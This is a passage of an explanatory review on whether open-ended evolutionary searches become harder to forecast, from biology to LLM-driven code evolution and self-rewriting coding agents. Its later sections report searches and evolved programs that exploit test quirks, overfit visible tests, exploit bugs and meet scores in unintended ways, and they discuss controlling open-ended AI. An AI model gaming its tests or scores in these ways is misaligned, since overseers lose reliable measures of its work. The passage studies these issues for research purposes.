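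Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish float at a constant depth. In their account it began as a lung. Water got into the lungs of some fish, and a sac that held both air and water could then evolve a new function, controlling buoyancy. The swim bladder also gave other species a new place to live, and a worm or bacterium might evolve to live nowhere else. Longo's group call this "enablement". The swim bladder makes such a worm possible but doesn't cause it to evolve, and natural selection never favoured swim bladders for housing worms.

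A simple program could print every possible genome up to any given length, because DNA has only four letters. But Longo's group argue that selection acts on what a part does for an organism in its surroundings, and that the possible uses of a part have no complete list. Printing every genome would not show which ones build an organ that helps a fish float. If they are right, this is an exception to the earlier pattern in which coarse descriptions were easier to forecast, because functions are a coarser description than DNA sequences yet cannot be completely listed.

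Their argument is not a proof. They ask whether anyone could name every present human feature that might find a new use in the next three million years, and they answer no. It is convincing that people couldn't write such a list, but it doesn't follow that no list exists. A critic could say that organisms and their surroundings are physical objects, so a detailed enough physical description would determine what each part can do. Even if a full list is impossible, forecasters may still predict some of its entries. Longo's group themselves point to the similar eyes that octopuses and vertebrates evolved independently.

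A growing list does not by itself cause the problem they describe. In some physical systems the number of particles varies, and each extra particle adds six dimensions to the phase space, three for position and three for momentum. Physicists can still make forecasts because they know what kinds of particle may appear and how likely each number of them is. Similarly, the earlier toy search that gains one option per step has an exact entropy because anyone can work out in advance how many options it will have at step 15 and how likely each will be. In evolution, by contrast, nobody knows what the new options will be.

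### Degrees of novelty

In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), Tim Taylor, who studies artificial life (lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems), divides novelty into three kinds. He builds on a scheme by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues. Their scheme starts with a model, which describes what the organisms in a system can be like, and a meta-model, the set of concepts used to build the model.

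| Kind of novelty | What an observer needs to describe it | Possible example among simulated creatures |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | The existing model | Limbs of a new length |
| Expansive | A new model made from existing concepts | Walking on legs, where creatures had only moved like snakes |
| Transformational | A new concept | Flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground |

A system has one of these kinds of open-endedness if it keeps producing useful novelties of that kind. A forecaster can model exploratory novelty by assigning a probability to each known outcome, even if the list of outcomes is astronomically long. To allow for expansive novelty, they would have to extend the list by combining familiar concepts in new ways. Transformational novelties, the kind Longo's group have in mind, would all fall under "anything else".

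These categories depend on the concepts the observer starts with. If the modeller of the simulated creatures had included movement through air from the beginning, flight would not be transformational. Banzhaf's group update the model as novelties appear, so an event such as flight counts as transformational only once. Taylor instead judges every novelty against the initial model, partly because each new transformational event opens up further possibilities. His version suits a forecaster who predicts further and further ahead from the start.

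Taylor also argues that a fixed set of possible genomes can sometimes produce transformational novelties in bodies and behaviour. If so, a complete list of genomes would not be a complete list of what organisms can do, which supports Longo's reply about DNA.

*Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) reports on a workshop in York where David Ackley argued that no finite system can stay open-ended forever. His argument concerned major transitions, in which individuals join to form a larger individual, as cells did in the first animals. Each transition leaves fewer and larger individuals, until only one remains. Taylor is more interested in what he calls effective open-endedness, where a system has too many possibilities for evolution to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe.

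At the same workshop, Alastair Channon pointed out that endless novelty can be trivial. If selection favours longer strings of ones and zeros, a population of strings will keep evolving new and useful traits forever, just because the strings get longer. A good definition of open-endedness must therefore require more than novelty.

### A definition based on prediction error

Hughes and colleagues proposed such a definition in *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of products X₁, X₂, X₃, …, such as organisms, images or programs. An observer who has seen the first t products predicts a later product, X_T. The prediction error is ℓ(t, T), and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

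- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty requires that for every future product, there is a later one that is harder to predict for an observer whose knowledge stops at a fixed time. The prediction error doesn't have to rise at every step, as long as it eventually exceeds any value it has already reached. Learnability requires that seeing more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict.

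These conditions answer two of the three questions about predictability raised at the start. Uncertainty grows as the endpoint moves further away, and it shrinks as an observer follows the search towards a fixed endpoint. Learnability is stricter than the earlier entropy result, which allows uncertainty to stay the same. That result also assumes an observer who uses all the information perfectly, whereas real observers may gain nothing from more history or may forget it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles, who finds the one on the chain rule harder to follow after forgetting what a derivative is.

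Three simple systems show how the conditions work.

| System | Average error in predicting product T after seeing t products | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1 + 1/t | No | Yes |
| Ten mutations, single peak | 0 whenever T is 10 or more | No | No |
| Archive, each entry a random step from the last | T − t | Yes | Yes |

White noise here means a series of independent random numbers with a variance of 1 around an average that the observer doesn't know. The observer predicts each future number by averaging those seen so far. After t numbers, the mean squared error is 1 + 1/t, where the 1 comes from the noise and the 1/t from the observer's imperfect estimate of the average. The error falls from 2 after one number to 1.01 after a hundred, so the noise is learnable. But at any given t, the error is the same however far ahead the observer predicts, so the noise isn't novel.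 Hughes and colleagues describe the opposite case as a television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. The viewer may keep seeing new things, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

The search that collects ten mutations meets neither condition. It has all ten from step 10 onwards, so later products are no harder to predict and the observer has no error left to reduce.

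An archive can meet this definition without becoming harder to predict as it ages. Suppose each new entry copies the latest one but raises or lowers a single feature by 1 at random. The best prediction for any later entry is the present value, and the mean squared error equals the number of steps to that entry. After 10 entries, the error is 10 for entry 20 and 40 for entry 50. After 40 entries, the error for entry 50 has fallen to 10. The error one step ahead is always 1, however old the archive is. The definition doesn't address whether old runs are harder to predict than young ones over the same distance.

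Hughes and colleagues give a real example, POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated agents that learn to cross them. Mutations create courses that an observer could not have foreseen, but each mutation is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to what it looks like. POET sometimes moves an agent from one course to another, and some agents eventually solve courses that agents trained directly on them could not. However, POET can express only a limited range of terrain, and it will stop producing novelty once its agents can cross all of that terrain.

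To deal with such limits, Hughes and colleagues also define a finite version, in which a system is open-ended up to a time horizon τ. For AdA, an agent trained on a set of 25 billion possible tasks, they put the horizon at about one month of training, when novelty began to level off.

The archive also shows a weakness in the definition. It is just a random walk, like the drift in mutation effects that Park's group measured, and few people would call a single wandering number creative. The definition also doesn't require the error to grow without limit. Suppose the random steps shrink, so that the average squared step is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. The error of a prediction made at the start keeps rising but never reaches 1. The archive still passes both tests, even though the feature is settling down to a final value.

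Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing how to measure error. An observer could therefore choose a measure that ignores the wandering number. But then that choice, far more than the two conditions, distinguishes interesting novelty from dull novelty.

### Whether the definition measures only ignorance

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Expert players find its successive strategies surprising but can learn from them. An oracle who already played perfectly would find nothing new in them, and an average player would eventually stop being able to learn from them. A critic might conclude that the definition measures the observer's ignorance rather than a property of the process.

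Hughes and colleagues reply that open-endedness can be measured once the observer is fixed, because an experiment can record how well that observer predicts. This makes the definition testable but still ties it to an observer. They also reply that all reasonable observers might eventually agree. By "reasonable" they mean observers whose predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. This reply is of limited practical help, since no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly.

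Comparing observers gives a stronger answer. Someone who doesn't recognise the digits of π will predict them badly, but all of that error comes from ignorance, because someone with a program for calculating π would make no mistakes. In the random archive, even an observer who knows the rule perfectly has an average error of T − t, so that much of the error comes from the process. For a real search, researchers could give the same history to forecasters of increasing ability and see where their error levels off. This would give only an upper limit on the process's share, since a better forecaster might reduce the error further.

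Such a measurement also needs repeated runs, because the definition uses an average over the system's randomness. Hughes and colleagues suggest estimating this average from identical copies of the system, but no such copies exist for the history of life.

### A limit for observers who know the rules

If a process involves no chance, an observer who knows its rule and starting state can calculate every later state. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove that there is a limit to what even this observer can predict if the process is open-ended in a strong sense. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop.

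Their proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The rule, the starting state and the number t are enough to describe the state of such a process at time t. The rule and the starting state never change, so K of the state can exceed K(t) by at most a constant. When the state becomes very complex, nearly all of that complexity comes from t.

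K is a poor measure of interesting complexity because it is highest for random strings. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore use three other measures, which give low scores to both regular and random objects. One of them, sophistication, splits a short description of an object into a program that captures the structure and an input that supplies the rest, and measures only the program's length. A record of a million coin tosses scores low because its program does little more than copy the input.

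A process has strong open-endedness if its complexity keeps reaching new highs and never falls far below them. This definition excludes a program that prints every possible string in order, which produces new strings forever but keeps returning to ones with little structure.

The proof then goes as follows.

1. Consider an organism or population that is adapted to its environment at infinitely many times, and suppose its complexity at those times shows strong open-endedness. It counts as adapted if a short program can reconstruct the environment from its state.
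2. Suppose some program could list these times in order. That program and the number i would then be enough to describe the ith time.
3. For infinitely many values of i, the number i has no pattern, so all the structure must be in the program, which never changes.
4. At those times, complexity can grow no faster than log log i. This is extremely slow: when i has a million binary digits, log₂ log₂ i is only about 20.
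5. The complexity therefore keeps falling back to low levels, which contradicts strong open-endedness. So no program can list the times.

The same argument rules out a program that lists any infinite part of them. This claim is more precise than that of Longo's group. The rule and all the possible states are known here, but no general method can find the adapted states in which complexity keeps growing.

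The result depends on the strong assumptions that the process follows a deterministic rule a computer could carry out and that it has infinitely many possible states. A process with only 1,024 states would have to repeat one within 1,024 steps and then cycle forever. Life on Earth involves chance mutations and a finite amount of matter, so it doesn't fit these assumptions exactly. The proof also covers only three measures of complexity, although Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that it extends to others that rate random objects as simple.

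The paper's one worked example comes from a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in which evolution searches for programs that run as long as possible before stopping. No computer can follow the model's rule exactly, because that would require solving the halting problem. The example is therefore outside the class of computable systems that the theorem is about, and the paper gives no example from that class.

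The theorem has no consequences for any finite run. A program can always list a finite set of times, if only by storing them, so the theorem is compatible with perfect forecasts for the first billion generations. It does not give a forecast horizon or a rate at which errors should grow. Even in the processes it covers, an observer can find the state at any chosen time by running the rule that far, though this may take as long as the process itself. Strong open-endedness implies undecidability, but an undecidable process need not be open-ended.

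### Uncertainty without probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A roulette bet involves risk. Knightian uncertainty, as economists now call it, covers events that nobody has thought of. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025), which Stanley co-wrote, quotes an example from John Kay and Mervyn King. Nobody could discuss the probability of inventing the wheel before someone had invented it, because "to identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel".

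The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction. He thought we may treat people as if they assign a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues answer that this is unrealistic in an open world, and ask how a cave dweller could estimate the year people would invent graphics chips. Friedman's approach is still logically possible, because a forecaster can always assign some probability to "anything else". But that probability doesn't help anyone decide what to prepare for, and past frequencies are a weak guide to it if each novelty is of a different kind.

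Evolution faces the same problem without any foresight. Lehman and colleagues describe its method as "diversify-and-filter". Lineages develop different ways of surviving, and events that no organism could have anticipated eliminate the lineages whose ways fail. In the late 1980s, for example, ships carried zebra mussels in their ballast tanks from Europe to the North American Great Lakes, where the mussels spread rapidly although they had never evolved in that environment.

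Diversity makes it more likely that at least one lineage survives an unexpected event. Suppose each lineage has a 10% chance of survival. If 50 lineages live in such different ways that their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If they are so alike that they all live or die together, the chance is still 10%. Diversity helps even though nobody knows the event's probability or nature beforehand. In practice the lineages' fates are never fully independent, so the benefit is smaller.

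This method protects the search as a whole better than it protects any one lineage. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years, and Lehman and colleagues attribute their extinction partly to predators such as early jawed fish. The zebra mussel example is also subject to selection bias, because species that reach a new place and quickly die out attract little notice. The paper relies on cases like these and does not report an experiment comparing diverse searches with uniform ones.

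Lehman and colleagues also believe evolution speeds up, because species keep creating new situations for one another, as in Stanley's example of trees and giraffes, and because useful parts such as proteins and nervous systems accumulate. If so, an old and diverse ecosystem could be harder to predict than a young one over the same number of generations. But a faster search isn't necessarily less predictable, and they do not measure how forecasting errors change as an ecosystem ages.

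## Forecasting evolutionary searches run by language models, from 2022 onward

Searches that evolve computer programs are easier to study than ecosystems, which nobody can rerun to find out whether they get harder to predict with age. A computer can store every program with its score and parent, and can restart the search from any point. Since 2022, many of these searches have used a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, to write new versions of the programs.

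### How the search works

Older methods for evolving code made random changes, which often broke the program. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain, Stanley and colleagues (2022) instead used a language model to propose changes, after training it on records of how human programmers edit code. To compare the two methods, they put up to five bugs into a short program and counted how often a single change fixed them all. With five bugs, random changes failed in all 100,000 attempts, while the language model sometimes succeeded.

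A language model can also propose changes that look sensible but are wrong. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* by pairing the model with an automatic evaluator. Their system, FunSearch, beat the best known results on some mathematical problems. Google DeepMind then built a more general successor, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines.

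1. A person supplies a starting program and a test that gives any program one or more scores.
2. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It sends these programs and their scores to a language model, which replies with a change to the parent.
4. It applies the change and runs the test on the new program.
5. It stores promising programs in the archive with their scores, and a later round may pick one of them as a parent.

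The test is a fixed objective throughout the run. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting since 1969.

A forecaster who knew only these percentages would expect AlphaEvolve to match or beat the record on about 19 of 20 similar problems, without knowing what any of the constructions would look like. But the percentages are shares of problems, not of repeat runs on the same problem, so they don't show how much one run differs from the next. They also apply only to problems where a computer can score the answer.

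### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its user gives it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

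The search starts from one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. In each round, a separate language model reads the records of a task that a parent agent failed and suggests an improvement. The parent then builds this improvement into a copy of its own code. Only the tools and working procedures around the agent's language model change. In the main run, for example, agents gained the ability to edit part of a file without rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

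A new agent enters the archive only if it can still edit code. This is a constraint in Stanley's sense, much like the requirement that organisms reproduce, and about half of the new agents met it. The benchmark score also matters, because it affects which agents become parents. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

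An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves 50% of its tasks and about 0.047 if it solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, and the search is about equally likely to pick either as a parent. Poor agents therefore keep a real chance of becoming parents, so the search can still build on stepping stones that score badly.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python software, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions that lacked one part of the method.

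| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change, so the modifier never improves | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always continues from the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The differences look large, but there were few repeat runs. The 50.0% on SWE-bench comes from a single run, which cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. They call this consistent, but if final scores follow a bell curve, three runs with that spread give a 95% prediction interval of roughly 29% to 52% for a fourth run. That interval includes the 30.0% from always choosing the best scorer.

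The search without an archive did much worse than the others, but its results probably vary a lot from run to run, because one bad change early on can spoil everything that follows. A single run is therefore weaker evidence about this version than about the others.

The small number of tasks adds more uncertainty. The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks, so the gap between 38% and 28% is five tasks. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2% for the starting agent. Some drop from 38.0% was likely, because the search picked the highest of many noisy scores, and that score was probably partly luck.

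In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, yet their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A search that discarded any agent scoring below its parent would have ended this lineage. This is one lineage from one run, and a small drop in score could be measurement error. For an agent that truly solves 40% of tasks, the typical error on a 60-task test is about 6 percentage points.

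Zhang and colleagues also put different language models inside the starting agents and the best evolved agents.

| Benchmark | Language model inside the agent | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
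| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

They conclude that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, but on Polyglot a gain of 16.5 percentage points shrank to little more than 1 with another model. The same edits can improve performance greatly with one model and hardly at all with another, much as sets of mutations that worked in one BCL-2 protein usually failed in others. A forecaster predicting how well an evolved agent will perform next year would also need to know which model will run it.

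### Whether a good agent has good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants in the family trees of finished searches. One search used the Darwin Gödel Machine, and another used the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which always modifies the best agent so far.

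They then tried a different forecast, which pools the results of a whole lineage. If an agent and all its descendants so far have passed S tests and failed F, the estimate for that agent is

S/(S + F)

For example, suppose agent A has passed 5 of 10 tests and its descendants have passed 20 of 60, while agent B has passed 3 of 10 and its descendants have passed 36 of 60. A looks better on its own score (50% against 30%), but B looks better on the pooled estimate (39 of 70, or 56%, against 25 of 70, or 36%).

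The table gives the correlation between each forecast and the best descendant's score. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and a correlation of 0 means the forecast doesn't help predict the score.

| Forecast | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pooled score of the lineage, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

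An agent's own score accounts for only 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score, while the pooled estimate accounts for 61% on SWE-bench and 39% on Polyglot. These percentages are the squared correlations between each forecast and the best descendant's score.

For this comparison, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent itself and the entire branch containing its best descendant from the pooled estimate, so that the estimate would not include the descendant it was meant to predict. The correlation shows that when some branches of a family do well, its best branch tends to do well too. Making the estimate requires creating and testing some of the agent's descendants, so it reduces uncertainty about where a search will end only after part of the search has been run.

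The comparison is less decisive than it looks in the table, for several reasons. The figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. If every agent counts equally, the pooled estimate's correlation on SWE-bench drops to 0.51, not far above the 0.41 and 0.44 for agents' own scores, although on Polyglot it rises to 0.87. Agents in the same tree are also not independent, because a parent and child often share the same best descendant. Finally, a search that picks parents by score gives weak agents few chances to have descendants, so it is harder to tell how good their descendants would have been.

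Wang and colleagues built a search, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that uses the pooled estimate to choose parents. With the same number of tests for each method, its best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 (50.0%) for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, although repeated errors disrupted the last of these searches. Wang and colleagues give one result per method, with no spread across repeat runs. The difference in computing time is larger, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine can test agents in parallel, so this difference may not come from better forecasts.

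Later systems may make lineages harder to follow. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from how an agent in another lineage handled the same task. An idea can then spread outside the lineage where it arose, and a count of an agent's descendants will miss part of that agent's influence.

### Predicting a change before making it

A search that pools a lineage's results has to spend compute on bad descendants before the results show that they are bad. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict whether a proposed change will help, so the search can use the prediction before testing the new agent. In each run, the search produced 40 generations of coding agents and gave every agent the same ten preliminary tasks.

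| Method | Median share of preliminary tasks solved |
|---|---|
| HyperAgents, which has no such predictions | 17.00% |
| Selective use of predictions | 29.50% |
| HyperAgents with one revision of every draft | 29.25% |
| One revision of every draft, guided by predictions | 36.50% |

Each figure is the median across runs of each run's average over all generations. The share of generations good enough for a full test also rose, from 5% with plain HyperAgents to 45% with selective use of predictions. But revising every draft once, without any predictions, raised the share of tasks solved by almost as much as the selective method. The difference between the last two rows, about 7 percentage points, is the fairest measure of what the predictions add. It is evidence of useful foresight one step ahead, but it doesn't show whether the model can recognise a change that hurts now but helps ten generations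 later.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes choosing what to keep without using scores. An agent's score doesn't show which of its parts are worth keeping, so coding agents inspect different versions of the agent and combine the parts that fit together. If agents could reliably recognise distant stepping stones by reading code, that would be evidence against Stanley's view that nobody can.

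### Scores, programs and repeat runs

If a test always gives the same program the same score, predicting the score can never be harder than predicting the program. In terms of entropy,

H(program) = H(score) + H(program | score)

If a search could end in any of 1,024 equally likely programs that all score 90, the score is certain, but there are 10 bits of uncertainty about which program the search will find. This calculation doesn't show how easy the score is to predict in real searches, or how many different programs they find with the same score.

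*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied the programs as well as the scores from 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four search systems, five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. It found that similar gains in score can come from a new algorithm, from adjusting the numbers in an old one, or from exploiting quirks of the test. Adjusting numbers was the most common type of change, but changes were more likely to help if they altered the program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in outside software.

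The route from the starting program to the best one took a median of only 6 steps in mathematics and 4 in competitive programming. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. A typical run had a few sudden improvements and then stopped improving. In at least half of the competitive programming runs, the best score didn't improve after the midpoint. For these searches, "no improvement in the next ten rounds" becomes a safer forecast as the run ages, the opposite of what we would expect from Stanley's picture of an open-ended process. However, 100 rounds aimed at a fixed score are a poor test of open-endedness.

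A high score may also not predict performance on new tests. Pelleriti and colleagues took 30 pairs, each made up of a search run and a competitive programming problem, and rescored the programs on hidden tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their programs improved on the visible tests but got worse on the hidden ones. On one problem, the system OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its visible score had risen.

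In small replay experiments, the same researchers took the exact prompt that had produced an improved program and sent it to a language model ten more times. They report how often the reply contained a usable program, how often that program passed through the evaluator, and how well it scored if it did. An average would have been misleading because the failures did not form a bell curve around a typical score. A forecast for one round of such a search should likewise give the chance of failure separately from the score to expect after a success.

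Results also vary between whole runs. *TurboEvolve* (2026) warns that this variation makes it expensive to check whether an apparent improvement is real. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search strategies on five tasks, varying both the number of separate runs and the length of each. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

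Which of two strategies looks better can depend on how many times each is run. Suppose strategy A always scores 80, while strategy B scores 70 in 95% of runs and 95 in the other 5%. With one run each, A wins 95% of the time. If researchers run each strategy forty times and keep its best result, B wins with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, because they are now comparing the best of forty runs instead of a typical run. Oved and colleagues note that papers in this field usually report one run at one fixed length, which can't show how much scores vary between runs or whether the ranking reverses.

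### Whether language models narrow the range

A language model learns what people usually write, so it might keep proposing the same few ideas across repeated runs. That would make the outcomes less varied and easier to predict.

The clearest evidence comes from searches without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), researchers had a language model change a program, then repeatedly change the result, regardless of quality. The resulting chains of programs narrowed and kept returning to a small number of programs and program structures, unlike a search with no preferred direction. The experiments included 120 chains with one model, 30 for each of four prompts, and another 28 that compared seven models.

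Someone who has seen a chain cycle among a few programs can easily predict what it will do next. But two chains could settle into different cycles, and then observing one would not help predict the other. To show that shared training narrows the spread between runs, researchers have to compare where separate chains end up, as well as how often each one repeats itself.

Searches with selection also reintroduce code they had deleted. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines their systems added were exact copies of lines the same search had deleted. Some of this may be sensible, since restoring a deleted line can undo a mistake, but many changes still add nothing new.

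The way parents are chosen can make the narrowing worse. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026) reports that ReEvo, a method in which a language model reflects on earlier results, tends to keep building on a few high-scoring programs. Forcing it to use more varied parents improved its results and, to a lesser extent, those of the other methods compared. *TurboEvolve* suggests saving effort by starting new runs from programs that earlier runs found, but the shared ancestors could make the runs more alike.

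Shared training can limit what extra runs achieve. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model's training lets it generate the idea a problem needs. If it can, each run has a 50% chance of finding the idea, and if it can't, no run will. A single run then succeeds with probability 15%. Ten independent runs with a 15% chance each would produce at least one success about 80% of the time, but ten runs of this model do so only about 30% of the time. An observer also learns much more from the first result than if the runs were independent, because one success raises the forecast for the next run from 15% to 50%.

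A search may still go beyond what its model learned in training. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues evolved programs that build simulated walking robots, a setting absent from the model's training data. They started with one mediocre design and kept an archive of good examples of many different kinds. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, though many could be variations on the same few ideas. AlphaEvolve's new mathematical constructions are stronger evidence that testing and selection can take a search beyond published results.

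An experiment like the one that separated chance from history in Lenski's bacteria could help here, with language models in place of ancestors. Running each of several models several times, on the same task and with the same test, would separate chance from the effect of training. If different models kept arriving at the same programs, the cause could be shared training data or a task with few good solutions, and a search that used random mutations would help to tell these apart. *Mutation Without Variation* compared seven models but cannot separate chance from training, because it ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt.

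## Steering a search whose endpoint is unknown

People who run an evolutionary search may not know where it will end up, but they still decide what it starts from, which candidates it keeps and what its products can affect. In 2022 Jon Krohn, the host of SuperDataScience, asked Stanley what safeguards could stop an open-ended algorithm from doing something dangerous. Stanley replied that controlling such an algorithm is almost a paradox, because open-endedness is about not imposing control. He thought people would have to try anyway, and that constraints were the way to do it.

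### What a constraint costs

Stanley said in the interview that every open-ended process worth running has constraints. A search without any would keep every random variation, and nearly all of its products would be garbage. Natural evolution imposes a demanding constraint by requiring each organism to be a "walking Xerox machine" that can build a working copy of itself. He thinks this requirement is why living things are interesting. In his thought experiment, a god gives a child to anything above a certain mass, with or without reproductive organs, and big inert blobs would then do as well as anything else.

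Constraints can also make a search safer, but Stanley expects that the more people tighten them, the less the search will explore, and that a search constrained too tightly will stagnate. He added that he was describing how such systems work and was not recommending either side of the trade-off.

A constraint can make evolution more or less creative, depending on what it removes. The need to reproduce helps by removing blobs that would otherwise fill the world, and the outer walls of the hard maze helped by keeping novelty search from wandering off into empty space. A safety rule makes evolution less creative because it removes candidates for what they might do, including some that would have been stepping stones to harmless results.

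Wrongly rejecting harmless candidates does more damage to a search the more steps it has to take. If a safety rule wrongly rejects 5% of harmless candidates, independently at each step, a lineage of 20 harmless steps survives with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and a lineage of 50 steps with probability 8%. If the rule wrongly rejects only 1%, the probabilities are 82% and 61%. A rule can therefore seem to have little effect when someone judges it on single candidates and still remove most long lineages. The search loses less if many routes lead to the same result, and more if the rule rejects a whole family of similar candidates.

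### Steering through incentives

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can control a creative search predictably and offer few confident answers. They distinguish what an experimenter wants (the ideal objective) from the rules that determine which candidates leave offspring (the explicit incentives). If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have their own incentives.

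In most machine learning, the explicit incentive directly expresses the objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something the experimenter wants. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to an economic regulator, who sets rules for many producers but doesn't design their products.

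Natural evolution can serve as a case study if we treat it as though someone had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, with no direct reward for intelligence. It produced humans, whose own incentives differ from that original one. Hunger and sexual desire helped our ancestors survive and have children, but people now overeat and use birth control.

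AI safety research usually tries to close gaps of this kind. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that this one also had good effects, because people who don't simply maximise their number of descendants can question their desires and pursue justice, love or knowledge. They conclude that open-ended search may conflict with safety methods that control a system from the top down. The example is weak evidence that such gaps are usually benign, because it is a single case and the people judging it are the ones who were freed from the original incentive.

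### Meeting the score in an unintended way

People often discover a gap between what they want and what they reward when a search surprises them. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures for first-hand stories. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions, which fell roughly into four groups. In the first, the search scored well in a way its designer had not intended. In the others, it exploited unknown bugs, found better solutions than anyone expected, or produced something strikingly like a living organism. They compare the first group to stories in which a genie grants the letter of a wish. The simulated robots in Lehman and Stanley's walking experiment, which gained distance by falling forwards, also fit this description.

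The same problem occurs in living cells. Engineers alter microbes to make useful chemicals, but this takes resources that a cell could use to grow. Mutants that make less of the chemical grow faster and take over. According to the review *Towards evolutionary predictions*, cyanobacteria engineered to produce formate produced less of it within days. Researchers then used a model of the cells' metabolism to find genes whose removal would make it hard for a cell to grow without making formate. Production in the altered cells had not fallen after a month. Making less formate no longer helped a mutant grow faster, so the researchers no longer needed to remove such mutants.

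The collection of stories can't show how often searches go wrong, because its organisers asked for surprises and published what they call a "greatest hits", with no count of the searches that went as planned. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event predictable once it has happened. People writing rules to prevent such failures may not think of an exploit that looks obvious afterwards.

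### Filters, human judges and closed environments

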